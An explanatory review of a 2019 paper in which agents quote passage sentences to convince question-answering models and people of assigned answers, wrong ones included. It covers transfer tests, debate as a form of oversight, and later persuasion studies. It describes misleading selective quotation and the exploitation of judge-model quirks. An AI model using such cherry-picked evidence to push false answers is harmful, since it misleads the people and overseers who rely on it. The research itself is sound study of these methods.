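# "Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&amp;A Models" (Perez and colleagues, 2019)

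## What did the paper set out to do, and how does an agent learn to convince a model?

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019) is a research paper on machine question answering by Ethan Perez, Siddharth Karamcheti, Rob Fergus, Jason Weston, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho, of New York University and Facebook AI Research. It appeared at EMNLP-IJCNLP, a joint conference on natural language processing held in Hong Kong in November 2019. The paper describes programs that quote sentences from a text to convince a question-answering model of a particular answer. The researchers assign each program an answer to support, which may be wrong.

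Perez and colleagues asked whether sentences that sway one model also work as evidence for other models and for people. They might not, because neural networks respond to features of text that no person would count as a reason, and a program built to change a network's output may exploit those features. If the sentences do work for others, which is what the title means by "generalizable", then the choice of sentences reflects something about the question itself and not just the peculiarities of one network. More broadly, the researchers hoped to get at the core of a problem automatically by looking at what a trained model responds to. They found that the evidence carries over to people, though to different degrees for right and wrong answers.

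The judge is the model or person that answers the question after reading the evidence. An evidence agent is a program that is assigned one answer option and picks sentences from the passage to get the judge to choose it.

### Exam questions with defensible wrong answers

Perez and colleagues used multiple-choice reading tests from two existing collections. Each question comes with a passage and a few options, exactly one of which is correct. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, with four options per question. The passages are written prose such as news, stories and advertisements. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) contains 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues, also from English exams, with three options per question. (Perez and colleagues give the sizes as 100K and 10K passages, but those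 figures match the numbers of questions.) DREAM texts average roughly 86 words, compared with 322 for RACE.

Exams suit the purpose because teachers write the wrong options to tempt a careless reader. In one RACE passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying "I don't have enough money to pay it". The question is why she handed it back. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter would tell her, because her fiancé had put signs on the envelope. A wrong option is that she had no money for the postage, and an agent assigned to support it can quote her words.

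Without such options, the experiment would measure very little, because an agent that has to argue for an answer that the passage doesn't support will fail however good it is at finding evidence. In preliminary experiments on SQuAD, a well-known test in which the answer is a span of words copied from the passage, Perez and colleagues found that agents could learn to convince the judge only of the correct answer. Perez and colleagues cite Sugawara and colleagues, who found that 5–20% of questions in tests of this type have only one candidate that could fit, such as a "when" question about a passage containing a single date.

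RACE and DREAM are also harder to solve by copying. Sun and colleagues found that only 16% of correct answers in DREAM and 13% in RACE appear word for word in the text. To win, an agent usually needs a sentence from which a reader would infer its option, rather than one that contains it.

### The judges

Perez and colleagues first train a judge model on exam questions in the normal way, giving it the whole passage and rewarding a high probability on the correct option. For each option $i$ the judge computes a score $L(i)$. A softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities that add up to one, then gives

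$$p_\phi(i \mid S, Q, A) = \frac{e^{L(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{L(j)}}$$

where $S$ is the sequence of sentences in the passage, $Q$ the question, $A$ the list of $n$ options, and $\phi$ the judge's parameters, meaning the numbers that training adjusts.

Perez and colleagues used several judges of different quality, partly to see whether evidence chosen to convince one would also convince another. The simplest judges only measure how similar two pieces of text are. TFIDF represents a text by its words, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and compares it with another text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. One version compares the passage with the question and answer option joined together, and another compares it with the option alone. fastText represents a text as the average of 300-dimensional word vectors learned from a large web corpus, so two texts can match without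 sharing exact words.

The stronger judges use BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, in two sizes: base, with 12 layers, and large, with 24. BERT reads the passage, the question and one option as a single sequence, and a trained vector turns its output into that option's score. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), so Perez and colleagues cut off the ends of longer passages.

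| Judge, reading the full passage | RACE accuracy (%) | DREAM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| fastText, passage against option | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| TFIDF, passage against option | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| TFIDF, passage against question and option | 32.6 | 44.4 |
| BERT base | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| BERT large | 69.4 | 64.9 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 94.5 | 98.6 |

These scores come from small models from 2019 and matter here only for comparing the judges with one another. Word similarity barely beats guessing on RACE and does somewhat better on DREAM. Both sizes of BERT score much higher, though still far below the human ceiling. Even the best judge got about three in ten RACE questions wrong when given the whole text, so an agent trying to convince it may be exploiting its mistakes as much as appealing to its understanding.

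A second reason for caution is that the judge is trained on whole passages, but the agents query it with one or a few sentences. It still returns a probability for every answer option, even though it wasn't trained on inputs that short.

### How an agent picks its sentences

Ideally, the agent for option $i$ would find the set of sentences that makes the judge's probability for $i$ as high as possible. Trying every set is hopeless: a passage of 18 sentences, about the average among the RACE passages in the paper's tests with people, has $2^{18}$ or 262,144 subsets. The agent instead builds up its evidence greedily, one sentence at a time. At step $t$ it picks

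$$e_{i,t} = \underset{1 \le e' \le |S|}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; p_\phi\big(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(i,t-1),\, Q,\, A\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of sentences in the passage, $e'$ runs over their positions, and $S(e')$ is the sentence at position $e'$. $E(i,t-1)$ is the evidence the agent for option $i$ has gathered by the previous step, which is empty at the start. The argmax is the position that gives the highest probability. At each step, the agent tries adding each sentence to its evidence and keeps the one that leads the judge to assign its option the highest probability. The evidence stays in passage order, and picking a sentence that is already there adds nothing.

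The greedy rule works less well when an answer depends on two sentences together. In one DREAM dialogue, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day, and a man says his birthday is in two days. Working out that his birthday is 26 December requires both remarks. Neither remark alone does much to support that answer, so the greedy rule may not pick either one first, and an agent that may quote only one sentence cannot provide enough evidence. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 85% of DREAM questions require more than one sentence, and Lai and colleagues estimate that about 26% of RACE questions require reasoning across several sentences.

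A search agent applies the formula directly, testing every sentence on the judge and keeping the best one. With a BERT judge, an 18-sentence passage and four options, choosing just the first sentence takes 72 runs of BERT, because the judge scores each option separately for each candidate sentence.

Search agents that use TFIDF or fastText (word-matching agents, for short) maximise the raw score $L(i)$ instead of the probability. The probability also depends on the other options, so a sentence that fits two options equally well does little to raise it. The raw score doesn't depend on the other options, so a word-matching agent selects the sentence most similar to its own option, or to the question and option together.

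Exhaustive search can be extremely effective at convincing its own judge. In one DREAM dialogue from the paper, a man imagines how machines might come to resemble people over the next 50 years, and the question is what the two speakers are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future (the correct one). For each option, a search agent found a sentence that made the judge, BERT large, more than 99% confident in it, so in this case the judge's confidence was almost no help in identifying the right answer.

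Exhaustive search tries every sentence in a passage on the judge, so it will find any sentence that sways the judge, including one that does so for no reason a person would recognise. A learned agent is a second network, trained to predict from the text how each sentence would affect the judge, and it chooses a sentence without querying the judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that this makes it less prone to exploit quirks, because a quirk that follows no pattern is hard to predict.

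All the learned agents are BERT base networks that model the BERT base judge, which is cheaper to run than the large one. In a single run the network produces one number per sentence, which it computes at the position of the token that ends the sentence. The authors trained three versions, each with a different target:

- The first learns to name the sentence that a search agent would pick. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice when a network must select one item from many.
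- The second learns to estimate $p(i)$, the judge's probability for option $i$ after reading the sentence. Its loss is the mean squared error between estimate and true value.
- The third learns to estimate $\Delta p(i)$, the change in that probability when the judge gets the sentence, again with mean squared error.

If the three networks predicted perfectly, they would all choose the same sentence as the search agent. $\Delta p(i)$ subtracts the same probability for every candidate sentence, so the subtraction doesn't change their order. The versions differ only in the errors they make. For example, the first isn't trained on how the runners-up scored, while the other two are trained on a graded value for every sentence.

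A single network can argue for any answer option. Training a separate agent for each option would make little sense, since "option B" means something different in every question. A binary indicator marks the option to support, and the network turns this indicator into two vectors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift its internal features $f$ to $(\gamma * f) + \beta$. Perez had used this method in earlier work on answering questions about images.

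Training an agent doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, because the training targets are the judge's own probabilities, which can be computed for any passage with a question and some options. Only the judge needs labelled examples. Perez and colleagues point out that a judge trained on a few labelled questions could therefore be used to train agents on a much larger unlabelled set, or on texts of another kind.

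To avoid running the judge model repeatedly during training, Perez and colleagues computed each sentence's effect only for the first step, when no evidence has been selected yet. The learned agents reuse their first-step predictions at every later step, so an agent's second choice doesn't take its first into account, and it may well quote two sentences that make the same point.

### Alone, free-for-all and round robin

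The formula above describes an agent working alone, without considering what other agents quote. Perez and colleagues used this setup to test how convincing the evidence for a single answer is. They also defined two kinds of competition, in which the judge sees evidence for more than one answer.

In a free-for-all, the agents for all $n$ options contribute to one pool. Each agent picks the sentence that would most help its own option given everything already in the pool:

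$$e_{i,t} = \underset{1 \le e' \le |S|}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; p_\phi\big(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(*,t-1),\, Q,\, A\big), \qquad E(*,t-1) = \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} E(j,t-1)$$

The only change is that $E(*,t-1)$, the pooled evidence of all agents up to the previous step, replaces the agent's own evidence. The agents choose simultaneously at each step, and if two pick the same sentence, the pool keeps one copy. Perez and colleagues hoped the agents would build a more informative pool by reacting to one another's choices.

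How much the agents react to each other depends on the set-up. The pool of chosen sentences is empty at the first step, so each agent chooses as it would alone. A free-for-all with one sentence per agent therefore just combines the agents' separate choices, and this is the form Perez and colleagues later showed to people. In longer contests, a search agent can respond to its rivals, but a learned agent that reuses its first-step predictions cannot.

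In a round robin, the agents meet in pairs, as in a sports league. Four options give six pairings, and each agent takes part in three of them. In each round the two agents supply half the sentences each, and the judge reads only those. The final score of option $i$ is its average probability over its rounds:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p_\phi\big(i \mid E(i) \cup E(j),\, Q,\, A\big)$$

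The sum runs over every option $j$ other than $i$, with one term for each of the $n-1$ rounds that the agent for option $i$ plays. Suppose the judge gives the first option a probability of 0.7 after the round against the second, 0.5 against the third and 0.3 against the fourth. Its score is then 0.5. The scores of the four options need not add up to one, since they come from rounds with different evidence, but they do rank the options.

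The two forms of competition differ in how much of what the judge reads comes from the agent for the correct answer. In a free-for-all over four options, three of the four agents argue for wrong answers. In a round robin, the agent for the correct answer supplies half of what the judge reads in every round it plays. Perez and colleagues chose the round robin for their experiments with model judges because it gave better accuracy in preliminary runs.

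A RACE passage about fire, in an appendix to the paper, illustrates the difference between hearing one agent and hearing all of them. The question is "Many big fires are caused...", and the options are "by cigarette", "by their own", "by dry grass" and "by people's carelessness". The last is correct, but the passage has some support for each option. It states that carelessness causes many big fires. It also states that a fire can start from a lighted cigarette thrown from a car or train window, from a broken bottle lying on dry grass, or sometimes on its own, as when wet hay begins to burn.

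Each of the four agents chose one sentence, and each sentence moved the judge model to the answer its agent was supporting. People who read only one agent's sentence also picked that agent's answer. When people read all four sentences together, without the rest of the passage, they picked the answer "carelessness".

A reader who saw only the remark about fires starting on their own could easily go wrong. The remark is true and appears in the text, but it describes what can happen sometimes, while the question is about many big fires. A reader needs the other sentences to notice that. An agent could mislead the reader just by leaving out the rest of the passage, without inventing anything. Perez and colleagues selected this example to show the method working, and we can't tell from one passage how often pooled evidence corrects a misleading quotation.

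### Earlier work on extracting evidence

Methods for finding the part of a text that drives a model's answer existed before 2019. Perez and colleagues say that work on interpreting neural networks inspired them, and cite *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which they group with methods for explaining what one specific model has learned. They also mention a system that Hai Wang and colleagues developed at about the same time as theirs, which extracts evidence for the correct answer as an intermediate step towards answering. Such a system has to settle on an answer, at least implicitly, before it can select the evidence, and if that answer is wrong, a reader who sees only the extract has little chance of noticing. Perez and colleagues instead give every option its own agent, so the judge can compare the best sentence for each and decide. This also lets them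 measure how far well-chosen quotations can push a reader towards a false answer, which isn't possible when evidence is extracted only for the correct one. They note that this kind of evidence extraction can be seen as a form of debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides.

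## Does evidence that convinces one model also convince people and other models?

Perez and colleagues tested whether the sentences that sway a model also sway people by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a question, its answer options and only one sentence from the passage, which an agent had picked to support one of the options. The researchers used 100 test questions from RACE and 100 from DREAM. They collected five responses for each answer option of each question, for a total of 2,000 responses per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM.

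Workers earned a bonus for answering more accurately than average, so they had a reason to look for the correct answer instead of simply going along with the sentence. For comparison, Perez and colleagues also collected answers from people who saw no sentence, and from people who saw a sentence that a human annotator had picked as the strongest support for the assigned answer. With no sentence, the overall match with the assigned answer on RACE must be 25%, because each of the four options is the assigned answer in turn and a person can choose only one.

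How often people chose the assigned answer (%):

| Who or what picked the sentence | RACE, all | RACE, right | RACE, wrong | DREAM, all | DREAM, right | DREAM, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 25.0 | 52.5 | 15.8 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| Human annotators | 41.6 | 75.1 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search, TFIDF (question and option) | 33.5 | 69.6 | 21.5 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 28.1 |
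| Search, fastText | 37.1 | 74.2 | 24.7 | 41.5 | 75.6 | 24.5 |
| Search, TFIDF (option only) | 38.0 | 71.4 | 26.9 | 43.4 | 75.2 | 27.6 |
| Search, BERT base | 38.4 | 68.4 | 28.4 | 50.5 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search, BERT large | 40.1 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 52.3 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned, names the search agent's choice | 40.0 | 71.0 | 29.7 | 49.1 | 78.3 | 34.6 |
| Learned, estimates $p(i)$ | 42.0 | 74.6 | 31.1 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 36.3 |
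| Learned, estimates $\Delta p(i)$ (change in probability) | 41.1 | 73.2 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

Every agent beat the no-sentence baseline overall. On RACE, the best learned agent got people to choose its answer 42.0% of the time, about as often as the human annotators did (41.6%). On DREAM, the best agent reached 52.3%, against 50.7% for the annotators. (The paper's text gives 50.5% as the top figure for DREAM, which doesn't match its own table. An appendix also prints 38.1% for the annotators on RACE. That looks like a mistake, since the same row has 46.4% for middle-school questions and 39.5% for high-school ones, and the overall figure has to lie between the two.)

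Differences of about a point in this table mean very little. A figure of 42% would have a standard error of about one percentage point even if all 2,000 responses were independent, and they aren't, because they come from only 100 questions.

### One sentence nearly doubled the pull of a wrong answer

People who saw no sentence still chose the right answer to RACE questions 52.5% of the time, because readers can often spot it from general knowledge or the wording. For example, one question asks which statement about deserts is not true, and the right option is that there aren't any living things in them. The judge model chose that option whichever sentence an agent gave it. Perez and colleagues note that sweeping statements like this are often false, so the wording alone is a strong hint.

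On RACE, a single sentence quoted by the best learned agent raised how often the right answer was chosen from 52.5% to 74.6% when the agent was assigned that answer. When the agent was assigned a wrong answer, the sentence it chose, though accurately quoted, nearly doubled how often that answer was chosen, from 15.8% to 31.1%.

This agent's sentences helped right answers only slightly more than wrong ones. They multiplied the odds of choosing a right answer (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) by about 2.7, and the odds of choosing a wrong one by about 2.4. Perez and colleagues stress that right answers are easier to support, and point out that the agent succeeded more than twice as often with right answers as with wrong ones. Odds are a fairer comparison than those success rates. People who saw no sentence already chose the right answer more than three times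 as often as any given wrong one, so the agent's sentences narrowed the ratio.

The claim holds up better on DREAM, where the search agent with BERT large multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 5 and those of a wrong one by only 1.6. Part of the reason may be that DREAM's dialogues are shorter than RACE's passages, which leaves an agent fewer sentences to choose from when it has to support a wrong answer, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

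The table also shows that the stronger agents improved mostly at supporting wrong answers. On RACE, the word-matching agent that uses fastText got people to choose the right answer 74.2% of the time, about as often as the best learned agent. When it supported a wrong answer, people chose that answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the best learned agent. On DREAM, people chose a wrong answer less often after reading fastText's sentence (24.5%) than after reading nothing (28.4%). They chose it more often after reading BERT large's sentence (38.7%) than after reading one picked by human annotators (33.5%). Perhaps a sentence that shares words with the right option is usually good evidence for it, while finding plausible evidence for a wrong option takes some reading comprehension.

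### Why learned agents did better than search agents on RACE

On RACE, the three learned agents that model the BERT base judge convinced people more often than the search agent that uses the same judge. People chose the search agent's answer 38.4% of the time and the learned agents' answers 40.0%, 41.1% and 42.0% of the time. A search agent finds the sentence that sways its judge most, while a learned agent only predicts which sentence that is, so the search agent would have done best if people reacted exactly as the judge does.

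Perez and colleagues suggest that the search agent sometimes exploits quirks in the judge, which a learned agent has trouble predicting.

The paper's example is a RACE passage about Yueyang Tower, a historic building in China. The question is what the tower was once named, and the options are South Tower, Xianmei Tower, Sanzui Tower and Baling Tower. According to the passage, a general rebuilt the tower in 716 and named it South Tower, so South Tower is correct. Baling is an old name for the city, not the tower. Xianmei and Sanzui appear only once, as the names of two pavilions. Search agents still found, for each option, a sentence that made the judge choose it.

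As a remedy, Perez and colleagues recommend giving the judge evidence for several answers at once. We can't tell from this example whether that helps, because the caption and the table give different correct answers. According to the caption, the model "correctly answers 'B'" (Xianmei Tower) after reading all four sentences, but the table marks A (South Tower) as correct.

An analysis in the appendix gives the hypothesis some support. The learned agent trained to predict the search agent's choice of sentence was right more often when that sentence had a large effect on the judge's confidence. People were also more likely to choose an answer when the sentence they saw had made the judge confident in that answer. The sentences that learned agents predict best therefore tend to persuade people too.

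If the hypothesis is right, people should find the learned agent's sentence more convincing when the two kinds of agent pick different sentences. That comparison would be the most telling, but Perez and colleagues don't report it. The learned agents also had no advantage on DREAM, where they reached between 48.2% and 50.0% and the search agent with BERT base reached 50.5%. Perez and colleagues attribute this to DREAM having 14 times less training data. On RACE, a search agent closed about half of its gap to the best learned agent just by using the larger BERT as its judge. Learning to predict a judge may therefore filter out some of its quirks, but the evidence is thin.

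### Transfer between models

Perez and colleagues tested other models on every question and answer option in RACE's test set. They gave each judge model one sentence from each agent and counted how often the judge chose that agent's answer. For every agent, this rate was above the 25% expected without evidence. The learned agents that estimate $p(i)$ and $\Delta p(i)$ had the broadest effect, and judges other than their target chose their answers more than 46% of the time.

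Each agent was most convincing to its own target, especially the search agents, which query the target directly. Similar models also tended to be convinced by similar sentences. The results on DREAM followed the same pattern.

The evidence transferred between models, so they can't all have relied only on patterns peculiar to their own methods. The result doesn't show much more than that, because the range of judges was narrow. Two were different sizes of BERT, and the other three only measured word similarity. A sentence could do well with all of them by being relevant to the question and sharing words with the assigned option.

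"Generalizable" therefore means only that the evidence tends to persuade other judges too, whether or not the assigned answer is correct. A misleading quotation that fools the target model, a second model and a person generalizes very well. The word also describes average persuasiveness across many questions. Even the best agent on RACE failed to persuade people 58% of the time, and two judges can be persuaded at the same overall rate by different sentences.

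### Later evidence on what sways models and people

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave language models two web paragraphs with opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They then edited paragraphs to see which changes made a model side with them more often. Stating at the top that the text was about the question helped considerably. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made the paragraph less convincing, although earlier research had found that such features matter to people when they judge websites.

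In that respect the models behaved a little like the word-matching judges of 2019. But Wan and colleagues ran no human test of their own and compared their results with those older studies of people. Their models, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are also long out of date. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) also object that the questions weren't neutrally worded, and that a model may agree with whatever a question implies.

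In their own experiment, Triedman and Shmatikov tested whether the same arguments convince every model, using neutral wording and human-written arguments on up to 107 contested public issues. They compared how often models took the "pro" side when an argument was present. The median correlation was 0.722 between models from the same family and 0.511 between models from different families, though Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly correlated with the others. This fits the earlier finding that similar models respond to similar evidence. However, the correlations don't measure how far the arguments moved each model, so some of the agreement may come from opinions the models already shared.

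The closest parallel to the 2019 transfer test examines whether passages help a model answer correctly, rather than whether they persuade it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, identified the passages that enabled each of four models to answer factual questions it otherwise got wrong. Each model did best with its own passages, which is partly true by definition because the researchers selected them by checking that model's answers. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% correctly with its own passages and 70.5% with passages chosen by people. More surprisingly, passages chosen by people generally worked better than passages selected for a different model. In the 2019 test, by contrast, the best agents' sentences were about as convincing to people as human-picked ones.

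Studies that compare models with people directly have found that the two agree more in general tendencies than in individual cases. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) reports that emotional wording usually doesn't change how convincing people and most models find an argument, and that when it does, it more often makes the argument more convincing than less. But the models' judgements of individual arguments didn't match people's well, although larger models generally came closer.

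Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, scoring between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 scored highest. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

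Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But replies that brought in new material worked better on people, while those that stayed close to the original post worked better on models. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3%, though only about 1% of replies were purely emotional. The low kappa scores probably overstate the difference between models and people in general, since another person reading the same reply might also have disagreed with the poster. Changing one's opinion on a disputed issue also differs from picking an exam answer based on one sentence. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that an argument that worked on a model will work on a particular person.

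Recent models also differ in how much weight they give the same evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had a better track record. They then swapped the track records and measured how far each model's choices followed the more reliable source. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source almost perfectly when asked. But the swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices, a shift of 100 percentage points, and had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. An agent that learned to convince GPT-6 Sol by quoting the source with the better record would gain nothing by doing the same with Qwen3.8-27B.

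## Does reading the selected evidence help a judge find the right answer?

A single quotation can lead a reader to a wrong answer, but a reader who sees the best quotation for every answer can compare them. Perez and colleagues tested this with a free-for-all in which an agent for each answer option selected one sentence from the passage. Mechanical Turk workers read these sentences in passage order, without the rest of the text, and answered the question. The researchers collected five answers to each of 100 RACE and 100 DREAM questions.

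With only the sentences picked by the most helpful agent on each test, readers answered 73.2% of RACE questions and 83.8% of DREAM questions correctly, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% when they had the full passage. The full passages averaged 18.2 sentences for RACE and 12.2 for DREAM. Readers of the selected evidence saw an average of 3.3 sentences for RACE's four options and 2.4 for DREAM's three, because agents sometimes picked the same sentence for more than one option.

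The selected evidence gives people less to read than the full passage, but lowers their accuracy by about nine percentage points. Perez and colleagues describe this as keeping 90% of the accuracy with about 20% of the sentences, but that comparison counts questions that people can answer without any text. Readers who saw only the question and its options scored 52.5% on RACE and 43.3% on DREAM. On RACE, the full passage raised accuracy by 29.8 points and the agents' sentences raised it by 20.7, or about 70% as much. On DREAM the share was about 80%, and readers' mistakes more than doubled, from 7.0% of answers with the full passage to 16.2% with the selected sentences.

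Pooling the sentences that different agents select can give a reader information that no single sentence contains. In the DREAM dialogue about the man's birthday, the agent arguing for 25 December might quote the remark about Christmas Day, and the agent arguing for another wrong date might quote the remark about the birthday. A reader who sees both remarks can work out the correct date, even though neither agent argued for it.

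### Simpler ways of choosing a few sentences

Perez and colleagues also tried selecting evidence without competing agents. One method picks the sentences most similar to the question and ignores the answer options.

| What readers saw | RACE accuracy (%) | DREAM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| No passage text | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Sentences picked by people | 73.5 | 82.3 |
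| First few sentences | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Most similar to the question, TFIDF | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| Most similar to the question, fastText | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Search agents, TFIDF (question and option) | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| Search agents, TFIDF (option only) | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| Search agents, fastText | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Search agents, BERT base | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Search agents, BERT large | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Learned agents, name the search agent's choice | 66.5 | 80.0 |
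| Learned agents, estimate $p(i)$ | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Learned agents, estimate $\Delta p(i)$ | 65.7 | 81.5 |

The 73.2% on RACE came from two word-matching agents. The learned agents scored between 65.7% and 71.6%, although one of them had been the most persuasive on RACE when people saw only one sentence.

The question-only method, which simply looks for sentences about the question, is the most awkward comparison for the paper. With fastText it gave 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. Only one of the eight agents, the search agent with BERT base, beat it on both tests, and its lead on RACE was 0.2 points. The eight agents averaged 69.8% on RACE and 77.8% on DREAM, so a typical agent did no better than the question-only method. Choosing relevant sentences clearly matters, since the first few sentences of a passage worked much worse, but the case for choosing them by trying to convince a judge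 is weaker.

Judges' accuracy was 73.5% and 82.3% with sentences picked by people, close to their accuracy with the best agents' sentences. This may be near the highest accuracy possible with so few sentences, at least on RACE.

### Why BERT large helped less than BERT base on DREAM

BERT large is better at reading comprehension than BERT base, and on DREAM its search agent persuaded people more than any other agent when they saw a single sentence. But readers scored only 75.0% with its pooled sentences, compared with 83.8% with BERT base's.

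Perez and colleagues explain this by looking at right and wrong answers separately. In the single-sentence test, BERT base was better than BERT large at convincing people of right answers and worse at convincing them of wrong ones. When a reader sees all the sentences together, a convincing sentence for a wrong answer distracts them. An agent can therefore become more persuasive on average while making the combined sentences less useful.

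This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account well for the RACE results. The search agent with BERT large and the learned agent that predicts the search agent's choice had almost identical single-sentence results, but readers scored 72.4% with the first agent's pooled sentences and 66.5% with the second's. Either the way the sentences combine also matters, or much of the difference is due to chance.

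### How much could be chance?

The paper gives no error bars for these results. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, can supply them. For accuracy $p$, measured from $N$ answers with $m$ answers per question, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1+\rho(m-1)\big]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between different people's answers to the same question. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a correction from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, also applies to repeated measurements.

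With $p = 0.732$, $N = 500$ and $m = 5$, the standard error is about 2 points if all the answers are independent ($\rho = 0$). If everyone gives the same answer to a given question ($\rho = 1$), it is about 4.4 points, because the four extra answers per question add no information, leaving only 100 independent observations. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating several answers to one question as independent. His example, in which question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, corresponds to $\rho = 1/3$, which would give a standard error of about 3 points here.

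Even the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is slightly too narrow for a test this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 100-question tests and found that these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The best agents' selections raise accuracy by at least 20 points over reading nothing, a gain far too large to be chance. The loss against the full passage is probably real too, since it occurs with every agent on both tests. The best agents' lead over question-only selection is less certain, because it is only 3.5 points on RACE and 4.7 on DREAM, and those agents were the highest scorers out of eight. If eight equally good agents each had an independent error of 2 points, the luckiest would score nearly 3 points above their average.

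Comparing the methods question by question would be more precise, because it cancels out differences in question difficulty that affect every method. Miller recommends this whenever two systems answer the same questions. Perez and colleagues report only averages, which aren't enough for this comparison.

### Answers that the wording gives away

The RACE question about deserts, where sweeping wording hints at the answer, asks which of these statements is not true:

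- The greatest desert makers are humans.
- There aren't any living things in the deserts.
- Deserts have been growing quickly.
- The size of the deserts is always changing.

The passage describes plants with hard needles instead of leaves, and men on motorcycles who keep sheep and goats away from young trees. A reader can be suspicious of "there aren't any" without these details, and may already know that plants and animals live in deserts.

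Quoting the passage works against the agents for the other options here. One agent can quote the sentence stating that humans are the greatest makers of deserts, but this proves its option true and so rules it out as the answer. If the agents for the wrong options all quote their most relevant sentences, the reader can find the right option by elimination.

Research on current language models distinguishes between superficial cues and real reasoning in cases like this. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a model that sees four options but no question. The model could pick "soda can" just because it is the only drink, or it could notice that the other three items don't degrade and infer that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models, in their written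 reasoning, used shallow cues but also recalled facts and eliminated inaccurate options. The 2019 experiment can't show how much cues and reasoning each contributed to the 52.5% that people scored on RACE without the passage.

That figure is unusually high. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, asked people to guess the answers to 648 RACE questions without the passages, and about 39% of the guesses were right. The workers in the 2019 experiment also did better with the full passage, scoring 82.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Turk workers whom Lai and colleagues tested on RACE. Either the 100 questions were easier than usual or the workers were more careful. Perez and colleagues excluded people who did poorly on a few sample questions or answered much faster than others, which would help explain the difference.

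Berzak and colleagues also found that for 18.3% of the RACE questions, all three people who checked them agreed that there wasn't exactly one correct answer. Some of the readers' "mistakes" may therefore be reasonable answers to bad questions, whichever sentences they saw.

### Helping a model with harder questions

Perez and colleagues also tested whether selected sentences help a model answer questions harder than those it learned from. They trained a BERT base judge on an easy part of RACE, then gave it harder questions with either the full passage or sentences from a round robin between agents.

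In two of the tests, the judge learned only from RACE passages with at most 12 sentences, about a tenth of the collection. It then answered questions about passages with at least 27 sentences, from RACE in one test and from DREAM in the other. In the third test, the judge learned from middle-school questions and answered high-school ones. The learned agent trained on all of RACE, without the correct answers.

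| What the judge read | Long RACE (%) | Long DREAM (%) | High-school RACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage text | 40.2 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Full passage | 44.1 | 65.0 | 50.7 |
| Random sentences | 44.7 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Search agents, TFIDF (question and option) | 48.0 | 67.3 | 50.4 |
| Search agents, TFIDF (option only) | 47.9 | 64.6 | 51.0 |
| Search agents, fastText | 50.2 | 64.2 | 50.8 |
| Search agents, BERT base | 49.6 | 68.9 | 53.0 |
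| Learned agents, estimate $p(i)$ | 50.0 | 66.9 | 51.9 |
| Full passage, judge trained on all of RACE | 60.0 | 71.2 | 63.2 |

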